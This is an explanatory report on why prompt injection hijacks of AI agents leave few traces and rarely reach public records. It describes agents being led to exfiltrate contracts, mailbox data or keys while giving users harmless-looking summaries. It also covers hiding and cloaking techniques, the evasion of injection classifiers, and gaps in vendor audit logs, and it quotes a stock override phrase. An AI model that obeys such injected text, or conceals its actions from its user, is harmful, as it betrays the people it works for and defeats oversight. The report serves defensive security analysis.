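# Why prompt injection attacks may go undetected and unreported

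## What prompt injection is, and how an attack becomes a public report

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. The term dates from 2022. The text can appear in a chat message, an email, a web page or a code comment. Its effects depend on what the model can do. A model that only writes may give a slanted answer, while one with access to a mailbox may send confidential files to a stranger.

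### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts the most likely next token, which is a word or part of one. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process until it has produced an answer. Most products built on such models give them more than the user's words. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) writes the response as f(p), where f is the model and p is the prompt, the text the model receives. The prompt consists of an instruction joined to some data. In a translation tool, the instruction might be "translate this page into German" and the data is the page. Whoever wrote the page has therefore written part of the prompt. If the page contains a sentence phrased as an order, the model receives it in the same form as the user's order.

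Programmers have largely solved a similar problem in older software called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. David C compares the two in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The remedy for SQL injection is to pass the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database can never interpret the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because all it does with either kind of text is predict the next token. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to prioritize some instructions or by putting tags around the data. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" helps less, since an attacker can reword the order endlessly. David C concludes that a complete fix may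 never come. OpenAI, which sells agents and would gain from saying otherwise, also thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever fully solve the problem.

An agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions such as sending email, running code or making payments. A tool call consists of the agent's request to a tool, the request's arguments (such as the recipient and text of an email) and the result. The result is added to the text from which the model predicts its next step. An agent working through an inbox therefore keeps adding text written by strangers to its own prompt, while holding permissions that the strangers lack. Security engineers have long called a program in this position a "confused deputy", and David C describes language models as inherently confusable deputies. To assess the worst case, he suggests imagining that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools.

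### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who tries to talk a chatbot into breaking its rules. This is often called jailbreaking. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023) pointed out that earlier work had assumed the user prompted the model. They showed that an outsider with no access to the system could plant instructions in data the system was likely to retrieve, and demonstrated the method on Microsoft's Bing chat and on code-completion tools. David C gives a more everyday example, in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve the candidate for interview.

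Indirect injection is much harder to notice than direct injection, because the victim did not write the injected text and may never see it. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports four hiding methods that the security company Barracuda often found: comments in a message's HTML code, which mail programs do not display; text styled to be invisible; text encoded in Base64, which turns words into a jumble of letters and digits; and zero-width characters. One invoice email that Barracuda described contained a hidden instruction for the summarising AI to add a fake priority task of changing a vendor's payment details.

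Some injected text does not need to be hidden. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers had used against ChatGPT the year before. The email opens with a pleasantry, follows up on "restructuring materials", lists a few action items, and says that the reader's assistant has full authorisation to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. A busy person skimming it would probably have taken it for routine office correspondence. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new-employee process.

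### Flaws, attempts and hijacks

News about prompt injection often conflates flaws, attempts and successful attacks, which need to be counted separately. A flaw is a weakness that an attacker could use. An attempt is injected text that somebody has put where an agent may read it. In a successful attack, or hijack, the agent did what the attacker wanted.

A serious flaw can have no victims. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a model to search for attacks on Atlas, its browser agent, which clicks and types in web pages as a user would. In one demonstration, the attacking model put a malicious email in a test inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the chief executive a letter of resignation. OpenAI used the finding to strengthen the agent.

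Many attempts can be made without any succeeding. Willison (2026) describes how Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to extract a secret from his AI assistant by emailing it. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none got the secret. The phishing emails that Barracuda analysed were also attempts, sent to get credentials and money. Mascellino's account of them includes no confirmed hijack, and Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

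*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 staged scenarios. Excluding duplicates, they made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded in hijacking the model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models. These rates do not carry over to crime, because participants could read the conversation their text would enter and knew exactly which tool call they had to provoke. A criminal would usually have to find these things out first. But an email costs almost nothing to send, so hijacks could still be common even if few attempts succeed.

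### Many demonstrations, few known crimes

Researchers have demonstrated many prompt injection attacks, but few criminal cases have been publicly confirmed. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July, and *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) draws on 36 prominent studies and real-world incidents. Practitioners surveyed by OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, rank prompt injection as the top risk to applications built on language models, yet it would not make the top ten if ranked on recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) stated that the company had not yet seen significant adoption of the technique by attackers. Google's sweep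 of the public web, published in April 2026, found mostly pranks and experiments, with little use of the advanced methods that researchers had already made public. Perhaps few criminals try prompt injection, or defences stop most of those who do, which is roughly OWASP's explanation. It is also possible that attacks succeed but are never detected or reported.

### The accounts assistant

An invented case illustrates the last possibility. A clerk in a company's accounts department asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's emails from suppliers. The assistant can read the clerk's mailbox, search a shared folder of contracts and send mail. It uses one tool call to list the new messages and further calls to open them one by one. One message contains an ordinary question about an invoice and, below it in white type on a white background, instructions to find three supply contracts, forward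 them to an outside address and leave the matter out of the summary. The assistant searches the folder, sends the contracts and goes back to the remaining emails. The clerk then receives a normal summary that includes the invoice question.

This is a concealed hijack, meaning that the agent's final answer to the user does not reveal it. Each part of the example has a counterpart in published work. In a hypothetical case from OpenAI's article on Atlas, an agent asked to summarise unread email forwards the user's tax documents to an attacker. In a scenario staged by Dziemian and colleagues, a user asks for urgent emails, and a fake marketing message instructs the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. In the successful attack they reproduce, the agent did so and returned a harmless-looking summary.

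This case depends on the assistant sending email without asking. OpenAI designs its agents to request confirmation before certain consequential actions, including sending an email, and a clerk who read such a request carefully could stop the theft.

### The five steps to a public report

The public can learn that prompt injection caused the theft of the contracts only if five things happen. A system must record the attack. Someone must examine the record while it still exists and recognise prompt injection as the cause. The company must then report the attack to someone outside, and someone must publish what happened, including the cause.

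A researcher's demonstration passes all five almost automatically, because the researcher wrote the injected text, watched the agent follow it and intends to publish the result. Attempts are also fairly easy to observe, at least on the open web, where injected text stays on the page for a scanner to find whether or not any agent follows it. A hijack inside a private mailbox has none of these advantages. We should therefore expect the public record to contain many demonstrations and attempts but few hijacks, whether hijacks are rare or are fairly common but badly observed.

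In the accounts department, the best record would be a trajectory log, which shows step by step what an agent read and did. It would contain the white text, the search of the folder and the outgoing message, in that order. David C advises operators to log enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including all of the model's inputs, outputs and tool use. A company that has not done so may have only its mail server's entry, which accurately shows that a message with three attachments left the clerk's account at 9.14 but makes the theft look like the clerk's own work.

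Even if the company keeps a trajectory log, somebody must open it, and the clerk already has a satisfactory summary and so has no reason to. Dziemian and colleagues note that most agent products display a history of tool calls, but that its length and complexity make it impractical for people to inspect. The company may learn of the attack only when a supplier finds its prices in a competitor's hands or the thief demands money. That could take months, and companies delete logs after a set time, called the retention period. If the attack is discovered after that, the investigator will have no log to read.

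An investigator who arrives in time knows at first only that three contracts went to an unknown address. The clerk may have sent them by mistake or sold them, a thief may have used the clerk's password, or the assistant may have made an error with no attacker involved. To establish prompt injection, the investigator has to find the injected text and connect it to the tool calls that followed. White text is invisible in the mail program, and text written like the restructuring email is visible but looks innocent. Suspicious wording isn't proof of an attack either. When Google searched the web for typical injection phrases, most of what it found was benign, much of it research papers and articles about prompt injection. Even a plainly malicious email in the clerk's inbox proves only that someone attempted an attack, since the assistant may not have acted on it.

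If the investigator makes the connection, the company knows what happened and can tell the suppliers, the police, a regulator or the assistant's vendor. Or it can just block the sender, remove the assistant's permission to send mail and consider the matter closed. Whether it has to report the attack to anyone depends on the law that applies to it and on what the contracts contained.

Even when an attack is reported, the public record may not identify prompt injection as the cause. A regulator might list the case as an ordinary data breach in which documents were emailed to the wrong recipient. The vendor might fix the weakness without issuing an advisory (a public notice that tells users about a flaw and what to do) or requesting a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities). Several people would then know how the contracts were stolen, but anyone counting prompt injection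 attacks from public sources would miss the case.

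## What traces a hijacked agent leaves

A company can investigate a hijack only if some system recorded it. Most companies run several systems to detect intruders, and these work well against thefts that involve malicious software or stolen passwords, but the theft of the three supply contracts involved neither.

### A conventional theft of the same contracts

Suppose a criminal wanted the same contracts from a clerk who had no AI assistant. The criminal might email the clerk an invoice containing a malicious program. When the clerk opened the file, the program would run on the clerk's laptop, capture the password and send it to a server abroad. The criminal would then sign in as the clerk, search the shared folder and copy the contracts. Security companies have spent decades building tools to spot each of these events. The table compares the traces these events leave with those of the hijack,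 assuming that the assistant runs on its provider's servers.

| Trace | Conventional theft | Hijack of the accounts assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious file | An attachment contains a program, which a mail filter can test in isolation | No file, only sentences in an email |
| Known signature | The program resembles one from earlier attacks | No fixed wording to match |
| Stolen login | Someone signs in from a new device or country | No new sign-in, because the assistant uses access it already has |
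| Unusual process | An unknown program starts on the laptop | Nothing new runs on the laptop |
| Network connection | The laptop contacts the criminal's server | The laptop contacts the AI provider, as it does every day |

A signature is a pattern taken from earlier attacks, such as a sequence of bytes in a malicious file. *ShadowLeak* (2025), an advisory by the security company Radware about a flaw in ChatGPT, explains why signatures work poorly against prompt injection. SQL injection has to follow the strict grammar of a programming language, so it takes a limited number of patterns that a filter can match. Prompt injection follows no such grammar, so a filter that blocks "forward the contracts" will let through a polite note about sharing the agreements with an auditor.

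The login is missing because the assistant already has permission to read the mailbox, search the folder and send mail. Security staff call attacks that rely on the victim's legitimate tools "living off the land". In the Center for Internet Security's *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026), an official of the non-profit describes AI tools as the newest front for such techniques. A conventional thief who lives off the land with a valid password may leave little more than a sign-in from an unfamiliar device, and hijacking the accounts assistant doesn't leave that sign-in either.

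### What the company's systems would record

The mail system would have two relevant entries. One would record the incoming message's sender, time and spam score. The other would show that the message with three attachments left the clerk's account at 9.14. Some mail systems also record which application sent a message, which would at least point to the assistant. But accounts departments email documents to outsiders all day, so neither entry would stand out.

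The identity system, which manages sign-ins and permissions, would have recorded when the clerk connected the assistant to the mailbox. On the morning of the theft, it would show no failed password or new device. It would correctly record an approved application using an approved account.

A network monitor, which records connections into and out of the company's network, would show the clerk's browser exchanging encrypted data with the AI provider, much as on any other morning. If the company's mail and files are also in the cloud, the contracts would travel between outside data centres without crossing the company's network. The endpoint security tool, which monitors programs and files on the laptop, would record that the browser was open.

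Agents that run on the user's own machine leave more traces for endpoint tools to find. The CyberScoop opinion piece *Why transparent AI agents matter more than you think* describes an attack that Mozilla researchers demonstrated on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Instructions hidden in a normal-looking code repository led the agent to open a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider can run commands on the machine. Endpoint tools have long looked for reverse shells. But a coding agent legitimately runs commands and opens connections all day, so a less obvious malicious action could easily pass for ordinary work.

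### Why alarms for malfunctions stay silent

Companies also set alarms for signs of software malfunction, such as crashes, repeated attempts and malformed output. A hijacked model may not trigger any of them. RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026) points out that such a model produces a fluent, confident answer, which monitoring systems treat as a sign of health. All of the accounts assistant's tool calls succeeded, including the one that sent the contracts.

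Kelly, writing on the blog of Waxell, a company that sells controls for AI agents, applies the same reasoning to a single tool call. The call uses an authorised credential to reach an authorised service. Only its purpose is wrong, and ordinary logs don't record purpose.

### ShadowLeak

ShadowLeak, a flaw named by Radware, shows that a customer's own tools can completely miss a theft. It affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour reading sources, which could include a user's Gmail, and then writes a report. One of Radware's test emails was the message about "restructuring materials" that OpenAI later reproduced. When a user asked for research on the day's messages, the agent read that email, found an employee's name and address elsewhere in the mailbox and sent them to an outside server without the user clicking anything.

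Radware's advisory reports that a simple version of the attack succeeded about half the time. Radware's longer technical article, *ShadowLeak*, reports that the final version worked every time in repeated tests.

Before ShadowLeak, most demonstrations sent stolen data out through the user's device. In EchoLeak, for example, the chat window loaded an image from an address that contained the stolen text. A company's web gateway, which filters staff browsing, could in principle record such a request, although EchoLeak's went through a Microsoft Teams address that companies commonly trust. In ShadowLeak, OpenAI's servers made the request. The data never passed through the customer's device or network, so the gateway, the security software on the device and the browser's security settings could not intercept it.

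Radware concluded that the affected organisation would have no forensic evidence at its boundary. But the malicious email was still in the user's mailbox, and OpenAI could have recorded what the agent read and where it sent the data. Radware sells protection for agents and had a reason to stress the weakness of existing tools, but its description of the route follows from where the agent ran.

The attack also left more traces during development than in its final form. The agent refused early versions, treated the outside address as suspicious and often failed to complete the request. A criminal who experimented on real victims would leave similar refusals and errors in the provider's records, but not in the customer's. A careful criminal would experiment on their own account and send victims only the finished email.

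Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it resolved on 3 September. Radware published its advisory on 18 September. Neither account describes a real victim. To guard against similar attacks, Radware recommends stripping invisible text from emails before an agent reads them, logging every action the agent takes, and checking those actions against what the user asked for.

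### Injected text that disappears

An investigator who suspects prompt injection needs the injected text, which may be gone. An email stays in the mailbox until a user deletes it, or until the hijacked assistant does, if it has permission to delete mail. A web page or shared document is even less reliable as evidence because its author can edit it as soon as the agent has read it.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) offers some evidence of how quickly injected text disappears. The researchers searched web pages collected mainly in October 2025 and found 4,608 injections embedded in the visible structure of pages, rather than in places such as comments that browsers never display. When they loaded the pages again in January 2026, 1,583 (34%) were gone. Some had been in job advertisements that had since closed or forms that had changed. Some sites may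 have shown a different page to the researchers' automated browser, although the team also checked by hand. Across all 15,387 injections in the study, at least 87% were invisible to a person viewing the page, so an investigator would have to read the page's source code to find them.

The same researchers also found that, of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. But a single crawl is far more likely to find text that stays up for a year than text that stays up for an afternoon. Site operators had also written about four fifths of the injections in the main crawl themselves, in many cases to deter AI systems from copying their content. Unlike a thief, they had no reason to take the text down.

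A malicious site can also leave the text in place but show it only to agents, a technique called cloaking. Websites routinely collect technical details about visitors' browsers, and these details often reveal that a visitor is an agent. Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, built a site that used them to show people ordinary programming documentation and show agents a page asking for a secret key stored on the user's machine. The attack worked on Cursor, a coding tool, with all three 2025 models Zychlinski tried, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The paper doesn't report the number of runs, so it shows that the attack is possible but gives little evidence of how reliable it is.

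Other work suggests that agents are not hard to recognise. Fayolle and Laperdrix (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, had six web agents visit test sites and could distinguish all of them from people and from one another. Software meant to disguise an agent often made it easier to recognise. SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) demonstrated that a site could show Atlas, ChatGPT and Perplexity different content from what it showed people.

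These were all researchers' tests, and none shows that criminals use cloaking. If criminals do, ordinary checks will miss it. JFrog's *New Invisible Attack Creates Parallel Poisoned Web Only for AI Agents* points out that scanning the page a person receives cannot reveal text that was never in it. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their data would miss such pages too. An investigator who opens the address in a normal browser would find harmless documentation and might reasonably conclude that the agent had made a mistake. Zychlinski suggests that security companies send out crawlers that imitate agents, which could work while the page is online. Once it is offline, the only copy may be in the agent's trajectory log, if the log includes page text.

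### Traces that a company can look for

The accounts hijack did leave some unusual traces. The contracts went to an address nobody at the company had ever written to. The assistant searched a contracts folder during an email-only task, and it sent a message when the clerk had asked for a summary. CyberScoop's article recommends behaviour analytics, which learn each account's normal activity and flag departures from it, and network tools that look for data leaving the company. The network tools would not have helped with ShadowLeak, but analytics applied to the mail system's records might well flag the 9.14 message.

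A trace is more useful when legitimate work rarely produces the same one. An accounts department writes to new suppliers every week, so an alarm for every new recipient would mostly interrupt legitimate business. Assistants much more rarely send email when asked for a summary, so Radware's advice to compare actions with the user's request is promising. This comparison works less well for broad requests. If the clerk had told the assistant to "deal with" the morning's emails, forwarding a contract could have been part of the job.

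Restrictions can also leave traces. If the company allows the assistant to send mail only to approved addresses, the attempt to send the contracts fails. Kelly notes that such controls can record blocked actions as well as permitted ones. The company would then have a record of a blocked message to an unfamiliar address, even if nothing had detected the injected text.

### What injection classifiers detect

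An injection classifier is a model, usually a small one, that processes text before the agent does and scores how likely it is to contain an injection. Text that scores above a threshold set by the operator triggers an alarm or is withheld from the agent. A lower threshold catches more attacks but produces more false alarms.

Models can differ widely in how many injections they detect and how many harmless prompts they wrongly flag. In *CourtGuard*, a test from October 2025, Google's Gemma 3 12B detected 96% of a set of email injections but wrongly flagged about 42% of a set of harmless prompts. Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4-mini detected 17% of the injections and wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless prompts. *CourtGuard* also tested having several copies of a model argue over each prompt, which reduced Gemma's false alarms to 26% and its detection rate to 74%.

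The most relevant test for agents is in Liu's *Passing the Test You Trained On* (October 2026). Liu took two collections of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo (office work, banking and travel) and τ-bench (customer service), and ran the correct tool calls for each task to get results certain to be harmless. Liu then planted known attacks in the data and ran the calls again. A third collection, BIPIA, supplied injections in emails, tables and code. The table covers six of the 15 classifiers. Detection rates are measured at thresholds that allow 1% false alarms, but the false-alarm column shows rates at each classifier's default setting.

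| Classifier | False alarms, AgentDojo | Detected, AgentDojo | Detected, τ-bench | Detected, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

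PIGuard was the best of the 15 classifiers on BIPIA and close to useless on AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 examples from BIPIA, and Liu concludes that a classifier works on text that resembles its training material. At its default setting, PIGuard gave the harmless message "Password updated." its highest possible score. False alarms also add up because one task involves several tool calls. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of harmless tool results on AgentDojo, which would have interrupted 69% of the tasks. The highest false alarm rate on tool results at default settings was 93%, from an older classifier called JasperLS on τ-bench.

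Developers usually report better figures than this. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much of the difference comes from how developers test. Fomin used the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier reached 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same 18 datasets as the training prompts, but 0.912 when Fomin withheld a whole dataset from training and tested on that. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) raises the same objection to classifiers with reported false-alarm rates below 1%.

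Even Liu's detection rates are upper limits, because the attacks were fixed and public, whereas a criminal can reword a message until it evades detection. Pai (2026), in *Blind Spots in the Guard*, found that writing injected text in the style of the surrounding document cut detection from 94% to 10% on one model and from 100% to 56% on another.

When attacks are rare, even a classifier with a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. If a company's agents receive 100,000 tool results a day and ten contain an injection, a classifier that detects 82% of injections with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about eight real alarms and 1,000 false ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would still leave about 100 false alarms. Missed injections would reach the agent with a low score attached, which an investigator might later take as evidence that the text was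 harmless.

### The 67% figure

Some vendors' blogs give a precise figure for how long hijacks go unnoticed. Kelly, for example, cites the Center for Internet Security for the findings that 67% of successful prompt injection attacks went undetected for more than 72 hours and that attempts rose about 340% in a year. Neither number appears in the center's summary of its report, *Prompt Injections* (2026), in its press release, or in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*, which goes through the report's examples. The press release says only that the attacks can be difficult to detect with traditional security tools. AI Magicx's *Prompt Injection Attacks* credits the 340% to OWASP instead.

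Kelly does not say how many attacks the 67% covers, who collected them or how anyone established when each began. Without these details, the figure is not usable as evidence. Even a careful version would leave out attacks that nobody ever detected, because they have no time to detection to measure.

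## What is logged and how long it is kept

The company's mail system, network monitor and laptop recorded little of use about the theft of the supply contracts, so an investigator would need the assistant's own log. Whether one exists depends on the product, the subscription plan, the company's settings and how long ago the theft happened.

### What a log must contain

To reveal the hijack, a trajectory log needs five things:

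- **The clerk's request.** Without it, nobody can tell that sending email was outside the task.
- **The outside text that the assistant read, and its source.** This includes the white text in the supplier's message.
- **Each tool call, with its arguments and result.** An entry that reads "email sent" is of little use without the recipient and the attachments.
- **Approvals.** These show whether the clerk allowed the message or the assistant sent it unprompted.
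- **Times.** These show that the assistant opened the supplier's message before it searched the contracts folder.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a log can record an action without enough detail for anyone to reconstruct it. Its example is a database call whose log entry omits both the query and the data returned. According to the paper, more entries of the same kind would not help.

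To check a rule such as "the assistant may email a contract to an outsider only after the clerk approves", a program needs records of the recipient, the attachment and the approval. If any required field is missing from every record relevant to the rule, the result is "undecidable", which the authors treat as a third outcome beside "comply" and "violate". For example, a log with no approval field cannot show whether the clerk approved an email, however many tool calls it contains.

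*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that ran existing agent logs through an automatic rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times. The checker caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because it could not distinguish approved actions from unapproved ones.

Shah and Kathrotia also measured the benefit of fuller records. They simulated 240 agent runs and planted a fault in half of them, such as a hidden instruction with a forged source or an old approval used twice. They then tried to trace each fault to the exact step where it began. A widely used tracing format led to the right step in 10.8% of the faulty runs, and a log of tool calls alone in 16.7%. Their fuller records raised this to 98.3%. They chose the faults and designed the records to catch them, so a real investigation would probably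 do worse. Still, accuracy fell to 48.3% when they removed the fields that link each piece of text to its source, and few commercial logs have such fields.

An attacker may also try to corrupt the log. In the study of existing logs, one planted line naming a false source defeated a simple source check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Shah and Kathrotia want the software around the model to write the log, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

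Someone could also alter the log afterwards. One protection is a hash chain, in which each record includes a short fingerprint computed from the record before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. A digital signature also lets an outsider check the log without trusting the company that kept it. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which includes scanning the call, checking it against rules, and producing a signed and chained record. A model usually needs between one and 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay. But a hash chain cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded.

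### What current products record

Vendors offer several kinds of record with similar names. An audit log usually lists events, such as sign-ins and file access. Compliance logs and session transcripts also contain what the user and the model wrote. The table draws on the vendors' own documentation, chiefly Microsoft's *Audit logs for Copilot and AI activities*, OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* and Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*. HIPAA is the US health privacy law.

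| Product and record | What it records | Content included | On by default | Retention period | Date of documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, audit log | Who used Copilot, when and in which app, and which files it drew on | References to files | Yes, if the customer has auditing enabled | None stated | Undated |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, compliance logs | Messages, requests to connected apps, agent runs | Yes | Customer must arrange access | 30 days | Second half of 2026 |
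| ChatGPT Enterprise and Business, saved chats | Conversations | Yes | Yes | Indefinite; Enterprise owners can set 90 days or more | May 2026 |
| Claude Enterprise, audit log | Sign-ins, file uploads, creation and deletion of chats | No | Owners can export it | Export covers 180 days | Undated |
| Claude Enterprise, saved chats | Conversations | Yes | Yes | Indefinite; owners can set 30 days or more | 2026 |
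| Claude Enterprise, sessions on users' computers | Prompts, answers, tool calls and results | Text only | No | Six years, or 30 days under HIPAA settings | Autumn 2026 |
| Claude through Anthropic's developer API | Inputs and outputs, held by Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Undated |
| Anthropic's Mythos-class models, including through Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds | Prompts and outputs, held for safety work | Yes | Required | 30 days | June 2026 |
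| Personal ChatGPT accounts | Saved chats | Yes | Yes | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 2026 |

Saved chats are kept longest, but they may be the least useful records of a concealed hijack. The clerk's chat would contain the request and a harmless summary, perhaps with a list of tool calls. Copilot's audit log would name the contracts the assistant opened, but the investigator would still have to find and read the supplier's email.

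ChatGPT's compliance logs can hold much more. According to Elastic, whose software collects these logs for customers, they include the requests ChatGPT sends to connected apps and any items that come back. If the assistant fetched the supplier's message from a connected mailbox, the injected text could be in the log. The company would lose access to it after 30 days unless it had downloaded a copy. An attached file might disappear even sooner, since OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that some temporary files in Enterprise workspaces can expire after 48 hours.

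Claude's session transcripts are the most detailed records in the table, but they leave out some content where attackers can hide instructions. Anthropic assembles them from the requests that reach its servers. White text in an email would appear like any other text, because the model received it that way. The transcripts omit images, PDFs and web search results, though they include the search queries. If the supplier's invoice had been a PDF containing the instructions, the transcript would show a placeholder for the PDF, followed by the tool calls that sent the contracts.

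By default, tool results are also cut off after 10,000 bytes, or roughly 1,600 words of English. An investigator can request about a hundred times as much, but has to know that the option exists.

The customer must also have switched on Anthropic's Compliance API, which supplies these transcripts, before the theft. Anthropic's course for administrators warns that nobody can later fill in records for the time it was off. The course recommends sending the records to someone who already reviews security logs, because "a record no one reviews isn't actually a control".

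Smaller companies often have cheaper plans with fewer records. OpenAI offers its compliance logs to Enterprise and Edu customers but not to ChatGPT Business customers. OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business* says that a workspace owner does not automatically see members' chats but can export a member's data where that option is available. It also says that members can create tasks triggered by events in Gmail. An email from a stranger might therefore start an agent while nobody is watching, in a company that has no compliance log.

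### Copilot's missing audit entries

A log can also appear complete when it is wrong. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, was testing a product feature that relied on the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a file, the log normally showed that Copilot had opened it on the user's behalf. Korman noticed that some of these entries were missing.

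Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that a user could keep Copilot's access to a file out of the audit log just by asking it to summarise the file without linking to it. This worked on any file the user tried, including ones that Copilot had never opened. It could also happen by accident, which is how Korman found it.

Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft the same day. On 7 July Microsoft marked the report as "reproducing", meaning its engineers were trying to confirm the problem. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, but the report was still marked "reproducing". On 2 August Microsoft told Korman that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that Pistachio could publish the next day.

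Korman asked when the flaw would get a CVE. Microsoft replied that it issues CVEs when customers have to act to protect themselves, and that this fix would reach them automatically. Korman objected that this contradicted Microsoft's published policy. Microsoft then explained that it had rated the flaw "important", one level below the "critical" rating at which it issues CVEs for cloud services. Microsoft told Korman in a call on 14 August that it had no plans to notify customers.

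Microsoft's reasoning does not help a company that has to rely on its old logs, though it makes sense for future ones, since customers had nothing to install. Suppose an investigator in September 2025 wanted to know whether anyone had used Copilot to read a contract in June. An investigator who found no entry would probably conclude that nobody had, and Microsoft had given the company no reason to doubt that conclusion.

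heise online's *AI assistant* (2025) reports that Michael Bargury, founder of an AI company, had already described the logging errors at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, almost a year before Korman's report.

Neither account describes a hijack that used this flaw, and in Korman's tests a user typed the request. But an attacker could have put the same request, to read a file and leave out the link, in injected text and so kept the most useful entry out of the victim's audit log. Pistachio sells security products and gains attention from a story like this, though Microsoft did fix the behaviour and rated it important.

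### Claude Cowork before August 2026

Anthropic disclosed a larger gap in Claude Cowork, its agent that works with a user's files, browses the web and carries out office tasks. In March 2026, when Cowork was still a research preview, Anthropic told customers in *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* that audit logs, the Compliance API and data exports did not include Cowork activity. Cowork stored conversations on each user's computer, where administrators could not manage or export them centrally. Anthropic advised customers who needed audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated work.

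Cowork was nevertheless on by default for these customers. The same article warned that the risk of prompt injection was "non-zero" and asked users to watch for suspicious actions. Companies could export some activity data to their own monitoring systems through OpenTelemetry, a common format for such data, but Anthropic said this did not replace audit logging. To investigate an attack, a company that had kept the default settings would have had to find the right laptop, and the history might no longer have been on it.

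Anthropic later extended the Compliance API to Cowork and Claude Code as a beta for Enterprise customers (*Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*). In *Securing Claude Cowork*, Harmonic Security, which sells protection for AI tools, dates the general release to 26 August 2026 and says the separate audit log export still contains no Cowork events.

The new transcripts don't cover Claude Code when it runs in Anthropic's cloud, when a developer signs in with an API key, or when a company uses the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A company using any of these has to keep its own logs. Cowork's OpenTelemetry export can help, but according to Anthropic's course, current versions include only metadata unless an administrator changes a setting. The metadata would show that the assistant had called the email tool, but not what the email said.

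### Zero-retention contracts and personal accounts

Some customers pay for AI services on the condition that the vendor stores none of their data. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says that the company normally deletes developers' inputs and outputs within 30 days, but may agree not to keep a customer's at all. Hospitals, banks and law firms have obvious reasons to want this. But if such a customer's agent is hijacked, the vendor may have nothing to examine, and only the customer's own logs could show what the agent read.

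A zero-retention agreement can make it unclear whether a session took place. When an administrator looks up such a session by its identifier, the Compliance API returns a "not found" error. It returns the same error if the session never existed, if its records have expired or if the administrator's key does not cover that part of the organisation.

Anthropic restricted these agreements in June 2026 for its Mythos-class models, the most capable it offered. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days' retention even for customers who otherwise have none, and it also applies on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. The company argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, each unremarkable alone. The same reasoning applies to injected text sent to many companies, because each victim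 sees one odd email while the vendor could see the pattern. But the policy keeps the data for safety work, and 30 days may pass before a victim suspects anything.

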